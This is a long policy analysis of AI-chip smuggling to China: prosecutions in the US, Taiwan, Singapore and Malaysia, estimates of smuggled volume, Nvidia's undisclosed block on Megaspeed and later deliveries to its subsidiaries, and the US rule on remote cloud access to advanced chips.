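| August 2026, Taiwan | Nine people, one an Nvidia employee | Taiwan to China, through places including Indonesia and Japan | 74 servers got out; customs stopped 56 | Not stated | Papers saying the servers would stay in Taiwan | Charged |
| October 2026, United States | Greg Lui of Earthmade | United States to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | 27 servers in one order; total not stated | Over $300 million | End-user papers | Charged and arraigned |
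| October 2026, Malaysia | The same suspected syndicate | One Asian country to another, through Kuala Lumpur airport | 30 servers | RM49.5 million (about $12.1 million) | None known; customs caught a false description | Seized |
| November 2026, Singapore | One person and two companies | Bought from a company in the first Singapore case | 917 servers | Over $100 million | The original buyer's claims about the end user | Charged; next hearing 4 January 2027 |

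The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some machines twice. The 917 servers came from Aperia International, one of the companies Singapore police had already charged with lying to suppliers.

The reports also disagree on how much was smuggled. Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* says the Supermicro-linked defendants are accused of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology. The Justice Department instead gives about $2.5 billion as the amount a company in Southeast Asia bought, and says servers worth at least $510 million went to China in one period of a few weeks. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" reached China overall but give no total.

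Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists eight defendants in the Taiwan case, while Stan lists nine. Stan says the ninth faces separate charges of siphoning money from a distributor, which probably explains the difference.

### Dummy servers and inside help

The most elaborate case is linked to Supermicro. Prosecutors call the server maker only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Supermicro and reports that nobody has accused the company itself of wrongdoing. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". After the charges, Liaw resigned from the board and Supermicro placed him and Chang on leave.

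According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose customers were in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Workers often assembled these servers in the United States. Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China.

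The defendants and Company-1's executives also allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the sales. Those allegedly involved included a Supermicro director. A compliance officer would ordinarily treat a senior colleague's word about a customer as good evidence, so this kind of deception is harder to catch than a false form from a stranger.

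To hide that the machines were missing, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to be storing the servers it had bought. Some stood in a rented warehouse for Supermicro's audit in August 2025. When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers.

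The Justice Department does not say whether the dummies fooled inspectors on either visit. But an inspector who only counted machines and read stickers could have mistaken every dummy for a real server. Switching on a random sample would have exposed them, since none of them worked. The staging also suggests that the alleged smugglers expected inspections and thought they could pass one, so a supplier that announces an audit and finds the right number of machines learns very little.

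The Taiwanese case also involves alleged insiders. Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted the group on 24 August 2026. Stan reports that the defendants include one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan operation and two Supermicro employees. The group allegedly produced papers stating that 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four left Taiwan by way of China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56, which had been declared as bound for Japan.

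Prosecutors say the group colluded "for enormous profit". Staff at a supplier can have a motive to push a doubtful order through, and they know what the compliance team will ask. An employee who helps a buyer make a false statement could also vouch for it inside the company. Better forms would not prevent this, so a supplier would need someone outside the sales team to contact the end user.

### An order that the chip maker checked

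In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against three people over an alleged scheme involving servers that were supposedly for a Thai company. One defendant, surnamed English, placed an order in October 2023. In January 2024 he asked the company handling the order to add two other people to an email thread about a compliance review. The company replied that one of the two ran a company based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread.

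In early February, the California company that made the chips for 600 of the servers also reviewed the order but could not verify the end user in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that its diligence process worked and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us".

This is good evidence that a chip designer can sometimes check who is beyond its direct customer. The designer was selling chips for servers that another company would supply, yet it tried to check the supposed user and found nobody it could verify. It did so before the sale, when it could still refuse to supply the chips.

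It is hard to generalise from Nvidia's success here. Earthmade's order for 27 servers allegedly went through in January 2024, weeks before Nvidia reviewed the Thai order. An order involving 600 servers may have attracted more attention than one for 27. If so, a smuggler could split a large purchase among several buyers, and a supplier would have to look for links between small orders as well as review each large one. Nvidia's statement also covers only what Nvidia itself supplied, so the accused may have found GPUs elsewhere.

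### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Outlook India reports that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has said the country does not enforce export controls that the US imposes without other countries' agreement, but will prosecute fraud and other breaches of Singaporean law. Singapore's police therefore had to rely on domestic criminal law, and they charged the buyers with lying to the sellers.

The Straits Times reports that the charges against three officers of the Aperia Group cover purchases from Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Chief executive Alan Wei, chief financial officer Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon allegedly conspired to tell the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li Ming, who controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that his company would hold the servers and lease them to others. The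 police have also charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life.

To convict on these charges, prosecutors have to prove that the buyers made false statements to get the servers, but not where the servers ended up, which nobody has publicly established. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone on to Malaysia but that it was unclear whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to Reuters. A conviction would therefore show that Aperia deceived its suppliers, but not that any of the servers reached China.

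The approach also depends on suppliers asking who will use the servers. If Dell had never asked, the police might have had no false answer to prosecute. The end-user statement makes lying about the destination a possible crime in a country that would otherwise have no case, which may be the form's most useful effect.

If a buyer tells its supplier the truth, Singapore has little to prosecute unless the buyer has broken some other local law. Suppose a Singapore company tells a supplier that it will resell the servers to a Malaysian firm, and the Malaysian firm then ships them to China. The fraud charge would not apply because the Singapore company did not lie. The supplier could have refused the sale when it learned of the planned resale.

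The newest charges involve buyers one step further down the supply chain. Fakti, citing Channel NewsAsia, reports that police accuse Shi Bingjie of 41 offences of acquiring the proceeds of crime. He was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, which together bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Police allege that Aperia obtained the servers by lying to its suppliers, and that the two companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from crime. Shi's lawyer told the court that Shi was cooperating with the investigation.

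A supplier could not do this with a contract. The police could charge Superphi and NJ Global Financial even if neither had promised Dell anything, because the alleged offence is buying goods obtained by fraud. But the police must show that the companies had reason to believe someone else had lied to obtain the goods, so a second buyer with a plausible story about Aperia would be much harder to convict than Aperia itself.

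Shi faces up to ten years in prison for each charge, and each company faces a fine of up to twice the value of the criminal proceeds. In the original case, police have seized about S$1 million and blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

Singapore's police do not claim that all the servers contained Nvidia chips. Fakti puts the value of the 917 servers at just over $100 million, or about $109,000 each, which is well under half of what Earthmade allegedly paid for each of its H100 servers in the same year. Some of the 917 may therefore have contained older accelerators or none, although a false invoice price could also explain the gap.

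The main charges in Taiwan also concern dishonesty. Stan reports that eight of the nine defendants are charged with forging documents and breach of trust.

US law applies to the chip wherever it goes, so American prosecutors can charge people who divert it abroad, but they still have to arrest them. The people who repack servers in Southeast Asia therefore run much less risk of arrest than the people who order them from California. Agents arrested Lui, Liaw and Sun in California, while Chang, who worked in Taiwan, was still a fugitive in March 2026. Four other defendants, whose arrests the Department of Justice (2025) announced in November 2025, were in Florida, Alabama and California. Prosecutors say that Company-1's executives placed the orders and helped to prepare false papers, but none of the three people in that indictment is an executive of Company-1.

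### What Malaysia can stop

Malaysian customs officers have stopped some shipments. On 15 October 2026, they found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport, Tom's Hardware reports. Cargo can usually pass through a free trade zone without full import procedures, which is convenient for smugglers as well as honest traders. According to Outlook India, the shipper had allegedly declared the servers as electronic components and meant to re-export them to another Asian country.

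Officials linked the October shipment to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted operations, including one involving the 72 servers that customs seized in June. Tom's Hardware values all the chips seized in the linked cases at about $25 million. Malaysia has not disclosed where the October shipment came from or where it was going, so China is only a reasonable guess as the destination.

The false description matters because Malaysia's law on re-exporting chips is weak. In July 2025, its trade ministry announced that exporting or transshipping high-performance US-origin AI chips would require a permit under Malaysia's export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The chips were not on the act's list of controlled goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all clause for unlisted items rather than a direct ban on unlicensed re-export. The clause requires exporters to notify the authorities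 at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that an item will be misused.

This may be why the government could announce a permit rule in 2025 and still admit in late 2026 that it lacked specific laws against physically re-exporting chips. For a listed item, a prosecutor would mainly have to show that the exporter had no permit, but the catch-all clause also requires proof of what the exporter knew or suspected. A freight company that had accepted a false end-user statement could argue that it suspected nothing.

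A false customs declaration is probably easier to prove, since an officer can open the crate and compare the contents with the form. A smuggler who described the servers accurately would avoid that charge but alert customs to what was in the shipment. Malaysia would still have to rely on its weaker law.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that one of Malaysia's other inquiries concerns whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware it had imported. Similar inquiries into other importers will be difficult until Malaysia gets the list of names it has requested.

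### How many chips in total?

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked largely from public information, and there was little of it. Smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end of that range and one of China's main sources of advanced chips at the high end.

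More recently, according to Outlook India, the technology news site The Information alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore, including Megaspeed, helped move around 240,000 chips into China. The alleged shipments were mostly H100s and H200s and were worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

If The Information is right, one network moved 240,000 chips, more than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Both figures could be right, because 240,000 is within Grunewald and Fist's range and the network may have operated for more than one year. The Information also described Chinese customers using chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Those chips never enter China, so anyone using the 240,000 figure should check that it excludes them.

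The Information's figures for the alleged shipments, 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion, are plausible together, but that doesn't show that the shipments happened. The figures imply a price of about $31,000 per chip. Earthmade's servers cost $282,000 each, and an H100 server usually contains eight GPUs, so that order came to about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

The criminal cases point to far fewer chips. At $35,000 per chip, the $300 million in the Earthmade case would cover about 8,500 chips. The $510 million in the Supermicro-linked case would cover about 14,500 at the same price, or about 10,000 at $50,000 per chip. The higher price is a possible guide based on the newer servers that Malaysia seized in October, which were worth about $403,000 each, if they too had eight chips. The 74 servers that left Taiwan would add about 600 more chips if they also held eight each.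 Together these come to roughly 20,000 chips, less than a tenth of The Information's total.

But the true figure for the Supermicro-linked case alone could be several times higher. If every server in Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases went to China, which prosecutors have not alleged, the same prices imply between 50,000 and 71,000 chips. Estimates for this one indictment therefore range from about 10,000 to 71,000 chips, and a total of the known cases would still leave out any undetected smuggling.

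### Why the cases cannot be scaled up

Analysts cannot estimate the total amount of smuggling from detected cases, because nobody knows what share the authorities detect. Malaysian customs stopped 102 servers in the June and October seizures. Smugglers would have tried to move 1,020 servers through the country if customs stopped a tenth of them, and 10,200 if it stopped a hundredth.

Detection is also far from random. An anonymous tip-off started the Singapore investigation, and a bank loan in China exposed the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai. Smugglers who quarrel with their partners or borrow against the servers are more likely to get caught. The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless smugglers, and careful ones could be moving much larger or smaller volumes.

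A few very large schemes could also account for most of the total. Prosecutors say that $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025. That is about twenty times the value of all the chips Malaysia seized in the linked cases. Even if an analyst knew that the authorities had missed ten schemes, the total would depend almost entirely on whether one of them was that big.

Recent charges mostly concern older shipments. The Earthmade indictment covers 2023 and 2024, and the Supermicro-linked one covers 2024 and 2025. The increase in charges in 2026 therefore does not necessarily mean that smuggling increased that year. It could reflect more smuggling in the earlier years, more investigators since then, or both.

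An estimate that started from supply would be more reliable. Server makers could total the accelerators they shipped to companies in Southeast Asia, and inspectors could count the working machines there by electronic serial number. The difference would include servers in storage, under repair or legally resold elsewhere, so it would give an upper limit for diversion from the region. An investigator would need sales records from Dell, Supermicro, Gigabyte and their competitors, and access to the buildings that house the machines.

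## What happened after Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed?

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of customers it would not supply, although no government had ordered it to. Between October 2025 and February 2026, more than $800 million of hardware containing Nvidia chips reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. Nvidia has not explained how. This is the closest available case to a real test of a condition that a chip supplier set for itself. The block did not keep Nvidia's chips from a customer that Nvidia knew well, but it is unclear how hard anyone tried to enforce it.

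### The customer

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the overseas spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes 7Road as backed by state investors. Senator Tom Cotton called it government-owned in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). By mid-2024 Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg later reviewed trade records and put Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed rented much of this equipment to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

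Renting computing power to Chinese clients was not inherently illegal, NDTV Profit notes, but US officials suspected that some of the chips were physically going to China. In September 2024 they visited a data centre run by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some chips still in boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation. This made them suspicious, but they had no firm proof.

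Nvidia said it had confirmed that Megaspeed had its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese shareholders. In spring 2025, four Nvidia executives had told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, that the company checked where customers were incorporated, who backed them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough electricity to run the chips. Megaspeed apparently passed these checks, but The Times found that Megaspeed's top executive, Alice Huang, and 7Road had close links to wealthy Chinese investors and to technology companies with data-centre projects, which a check of registered shareholders can easily miss.

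### A block that Nvidia kept to itself

Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. That same month, BIS agents and Singapore police carried out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore and questioned Alice Huang. The police were not satisfied with her answers and took her passport, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a later New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times. *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, Hindustan Times' account of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, places the block before the questioning. If that order is right, Nvidia was not reacting to the outcome of the interview.

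Accounts differ on why Nvidia blocked the sales. Jensen Huang said it was because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to have the boxes inspected. But in about August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had dropped Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that account from Bloomberg. Teter's explanation does not fit a June 2025 decision very well, because the Times did not publish its first investigation of Megaspeed until October. He may have been describing a later decision.

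Nvidia disclosed the block only in November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. A year earlier, Nvidia had told Bloomberg that it had checked with US officials, who said it did not have to stop supplying Megaspeed. By its own account, Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed five months before it spoke to Bloomberg. The two statements could both be true if Nvidia asked the government before June 2025, but anyone who heard only what it told Bloomberg would have assumed that Megaspeed was still a customer.

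Other signs pointed to a normal business relationship. Megaspeed was still an Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026. An internal travel schedule listed a dinner between Jensen Huang and Megaspeed in Beijing in July 2025, a month after the block, though it is not known whether he went. When the Times asked about Alice Huang in late 2025, Nvidia described her as a sales executive, but the travel schedule called her "Megaspeed chairwoman".

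It is not publicly known whether Nvidia told its server makers about the block. This matters because Dell or Gigabyte could enforce the block only if they knew about it. It is also unclear when Nvidia told the government. Senator Mike Rounds asked Huang when Nvidia had informed the Commerce Department, and Huang replied, "I don't know the details of that, sir," according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*.

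### What arrived afterwards

Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that, after Nvidia blocked sales, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The New York Times found in shipping records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware between October 2025 and February 2026. The records listed most of it as containing Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB300.

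The month Bloomberg covered falls within the five months the Times covered, so adding the two figures would count many of the same chips twice. If both counted the same imports, nearly all the hardware arrived in a single month. Bloomberg's figures imply about $45,000 per chip, and 17,544 chips would fill about 244 racks of the kind that turned up in Shanghai. This delivery was several times larger than a 600-server order whose end user Nvidia had tried to verify in early 2024.

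Nvidia also appears not to have known how many chips Megaspeed already had. It told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 short. Earthmade allegedly paid $35,000 per chip for its H100 servers. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost $1.75 billion, more than twice the value of everything known to have arrived after the block.

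Such a large gap could have several causes. The server makers may have reported their sales late or incompletely, or sold to resellers that Nvidia didn't recognize. Nvidia may have searched for "Megaspeed" and missed purchases by Speedmatrix. It may also have had the right figures and failed to pass them on. A supplier that relied on those figures to enforce a block could easily have missed another 17,544 chips.

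### How could the servers have reached Megaspeed?

According to Stanciuc, an Nvidia spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the June 2025 ban covered all sales and shipments to Megaspeed and remains in force. He added that the Commerce Department has since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Spare parts may account for some of the later shipments, but they are very unlikely to account for most of them. Deliveries in one month came to $787 million, or 17% of the $4.6 billion total that Bloomberg attributes to Megaspeed. No operator should need to replace that much of its equipment at once, and many of Megaspeed's older chips were of an earlier generation than the GB300.

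The permission to send parts also undercuts what Huang told members of the House in May 2025. He said nobody would risk diverting Nvidia's chips, because the culprit would lose access to Nvidia's services, including parts and repairs. Nvidia later blocked sales to Megaspeed, which the government suspected of diversion, but could still send it parts.

Megaspeed may have ordered the servers before the block. Nvidia announced the GB300 in March 2025, and large orders can take many months to fill. The Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had not placed new orders recently, so the chips that arrived in November may well have come from an old order. A single large batch also looks more like one big order than a steady trade through resellers. But even deliveries from an old order would conflict with Nvidia's account of the block, which covered shipments as well as sales.

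The servers probably came from a server maker, since that is how Nvidia usually sells its GPUs. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary bought this way, from a Gigabyte unit among others, but Reuters's dates for those purchases are too broad to show whether Gigabyte shipped anything after June 2025. If a server maker filled the order, the chips could have reached Megaspeed even if Nvidia refused every sale to the company, because the block would have covered only Nvidia's direct sales.

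The block may also have covered the parent company but not its subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, asked whether it applied to Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, the Indonesian subsidiary. The Commerce Department has not said, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal*, an article on the partisan site RedState. The question matters because the deliveries the Times reported went to the Malaysian subsidiary. Nvidia could hardly claim ignorance of the Malaysian business, because its staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres there.

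Finally, Nvidia may not have applied the block. The Times concluded, partly from internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events, that Nvidia flouted its own block list "at times". After lawmakers questioned Teter in December, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, said Teter in many cases gave detailed accounts of Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government. If so, people inside Nvidia knew more about its customers than Huang's testimony suggested, which would make it harder to blame the deliveries on ignorance.

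Spare parts are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the shipments, and the evidence suggests that a subsidiary, and probably a server maker, was involved. It doesn't show whether Nvidia let an old order through or missed a new one, or whether Speedmatrix was missing from the block list or was on it and nobody checked. Several of these failures may have happened together. The purchase orders, the block list entry and Nvidia's messages to its server makers would probably settle these questions, but none of them is public. The Times showed Nvidia some of the shipping records in November 2026 and got no explanation. Teter said in a statement that the "voluntary block remains in place".

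### Did anyone find the chips?

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The following month, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. The second statement suggests that the first checks were incomplete.

Nvidia also told the US government that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of the eight told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia's account could still be accurate. A landlord might know its tenant as Speedmatrix, the servers might have moved out after the visit, or an operator might have denied a connection with Megaspeed because it had become embarrassing. But if Megaspeed's servers were never in the two operators' buildings, part of the evidence that Nvidia gave the government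 was wrong.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. It says that US authorities, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia all inspected its operations and found no evidence of violations. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because US officials and Nvidia's staff both found equipment still in its boxes. In their June 2025 check, BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore, where the Times had found a nearly empty office, but most of the servers were in Malaysia and Indonesia.

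None of this shows that the chips went to China. The GB300s delivered in November 2025 may be running in Malaysia, where a Chinese company could have rented them without moving them. Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and Huang wrote in his Senate testimony that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Two days earlier, he had told the House that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*, but he did not attribute them to Megaspeed. He added in the Senate that recent media reports had raised new questions about the company and that he wanted a full investigation, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

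### Seventeen months to a public ban

The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and could have restricted the company's purchases without a criminal trial. In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents refused to meet him, and Kessler told them to follow procedure strictly. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that some officials feared the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its investigation and took over.

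NDTV Profit cautions that this sequence does not establish that Nvidia got favourable treatment or that Teter's email caused the transfer. The Justice Department has not charged Megaspeed, and its criminal investigation is still open. A Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent to Nvidia, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. The letters could show what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and when.

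Until November 2026, Nvidia's private block was the main restriction aimed specifically at Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted a government ban for months. On 23 November, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its public list of companies that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion has happened.

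The listing names seven companies, including Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. According to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, shipments already in transit get a 30-day grace period. The large delivery in November 2025 arrived about five months after Nvidia's block, so a similar grace period would not have covered it.

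McGuire doubted that the ban would have much effect. BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. A BIS spokesman likewise says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Less powerful chips may still fall outside the listing.

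Every server maker can read the Entity List, and it names the subsidiaries, which solves two of the problems that may have caused Nvidia's own block to fail. It also gives server makers their own legal reason to refuse an order, regardless of what Nvidia wants. Malaysia's government has said it will tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, which goes further than refusing to sell them more chips.

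### Stopping four countries at once

Within days of the listing, Nvidia reportedly also stopped Dell and Supermicro from shipping orders to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Three people cited in a Financial Times article republished by CNA said the two companies had told buyers that Nvidia would not allow the shipments. Nvidia and its partners were trying to work out how to comply with a new US licensing rule. Nvidia declined to comment. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), published by Indian Defense News, a minor outlet, describes the halt as temporary and cites an unnamed source who says there is a way to release the delayed servers eventually.

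If the reports are accurate, Nvidia can stop a server maker from selling to a particular customer. This weakens one possible defence of the Megaspeed deliveries, that Nvidia could not control what its partners sold. Nvidia could probably have asked Dell, Supermicro and Gigabyte to refuse Megaspeed in June 2025. But in November 2026 the server makers also had to obey the new rule themselves, so nobody outside these companies can tell how many would have stopped if Nvidia had asked and no law had required it.

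A supplier can probably stop direct deliveries to a region more easily than deliveries to one buyer. A server maker can block a country just by checking the delivery address, but to block Megaspeed it has to recognise Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International and any new company the same people set up. Somebody must keep that list of names up to date and send it to every server maker and distributor. Even then, a reseller could buy the servers under its own name and pass them on.

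But a delivery address is easy to change. If Nvidia halts shipments to Malaysia, a buyer can have the servers sent to a company in Japan or Taiwan and move them afterwards. Taiwanese prosecutors allege something similar about the servers whose papers said they would stay in Taiwan. A regional halt also doesn't affect machines already in the region, including whatever Megaspeed imported after the block.

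Nvidia would also find a regional halt much harder to maintain than its block on Megaspeed. The $787 million delivery to Megaspeed was worth less than 0.4% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, so losing one such customer would barely reduce its revenue. A halt across four countries would also cut off honest buyers, including Firmus Grid, a Nvidia-backed neocloud that is planning Malaysian data centres to support OpenAI. American companies and Nvidia's own partners will therefore press it to resume shipments, which nobody was likely to do for Megaspeed.

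There is no public evidence yet that the regional halt has worked. Nvidia also said its block on Megaspeed was in force, but Bloomberg found the later deliveries in Malaysian trade records. Reporters could use the same records to check whether servers stop arriving in December 2026 and the following months.

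## What does cloud rental hide?

Trade records can show whether servers are still arriving in Malaysia, but not who uses those already there. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a customer in a restricted country who remotely rents a chip that stays in a data centre abroad. Because the chip never moves, the sale records remain accurate and a site visit would find nothing missing.

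### Who sees what in a rental

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company, the operator, rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore for a year. The reseller rents all of them to the tenant, a Chinese developer's local subsidiary, which uses them to train a model.

The operator has a contract with the reseller and receives the reseller's payments. It knows it supplied about 8.8 million chip-hours over the year, and its meters show the servers drawing up to about 1.3 megawatts. It can also measure how much data enters and leaves. But if the tenant logs in through the reseller's accounts, the operator may never learn the tenant's name.

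How much a cloud operator can see inside its machines depends on the type of rental. If the operator runs the software that assigns jobs to chips, it can see how many chips each job uses, how long the job lasts and how busy the chips are. In a bare-metal rental, the operator hands over whole servers and the tenant installs its own software, so the operator can mostly observe only what is visible from outside the machines.

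| Information | Operator | Reseller | Tenant | What ordinarily reaches the chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The reseller | The name the tenant gave | Itself and its parent company | The operator's name, if a server maker reports it |
| Payment | From the reseller | From the tenant | Its own spending with every provider | Nothing |
| Chip-hours | Total for the reseller | Total for the tenant | Its own total with every provider | Nothing |
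| Power | Metered | Usually nothing | A rough idea | Nothing |
| Network traffic | Volumes and some addresses | Some, if it runs the login service | All of its own | Nothing |
| Content | Very little in a bare-metal rental | Usually little | Everything | Whatever the tenant shows a support engineer |

Only the tenant knows its total use, because it may also rent from other operators. The chip supplier knows less than the operator in every row. Nvidia would have to ask the operator for the tenant's name, and the operator would have to ask the reseller.

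### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. ByteDance's planned lease from Aolani would have been similar, and Alibaba was a large customer of Megaspeed.

Renting gave these companies access to chips they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this demand to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of advanced AI chips. It also asks why anyone would smuggle chips into China when renting them abroad appeared to be lawful. One possible answer is that a cloud provider can cut off its customers, a risk that companies avoid by having the chips in China. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad, which makes a foreign cluster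 less useful for some work.

Renting capacity abroad was not in itself illegal before November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the US export regulations. BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the user any hardware, software or technology.

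BIS now claims that some of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the relevant control to 17 November 2023. The control restricted advanced chips sent to third countries for companies headquartered in China, among other places, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it covered their foreign subsidiaries. But the 2023 text did not expressly settle whether a chip that a Malaysian cloud company buys and rents to a Chinese company is "for" the Chinese company.

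BIS answered in November 2026 that it is, if the Chinese company is the data centre's exclusive or primary remote user. "Primary" means using more than half of the total computing power. BIS said companies that had broken this requirement should report themselves.

Lawyers doubt BIS's account of its earlier rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as a retroactive ban. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law.

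BIS's support for the bill suggests it was unsure it already had the power, although an agency may also back a bill just to remove doubt. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule even now. A company that rented to a Chinese customer in 2024 therefore has to decide whether to admit to a rental it may have had good reason to think was lawful.

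### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

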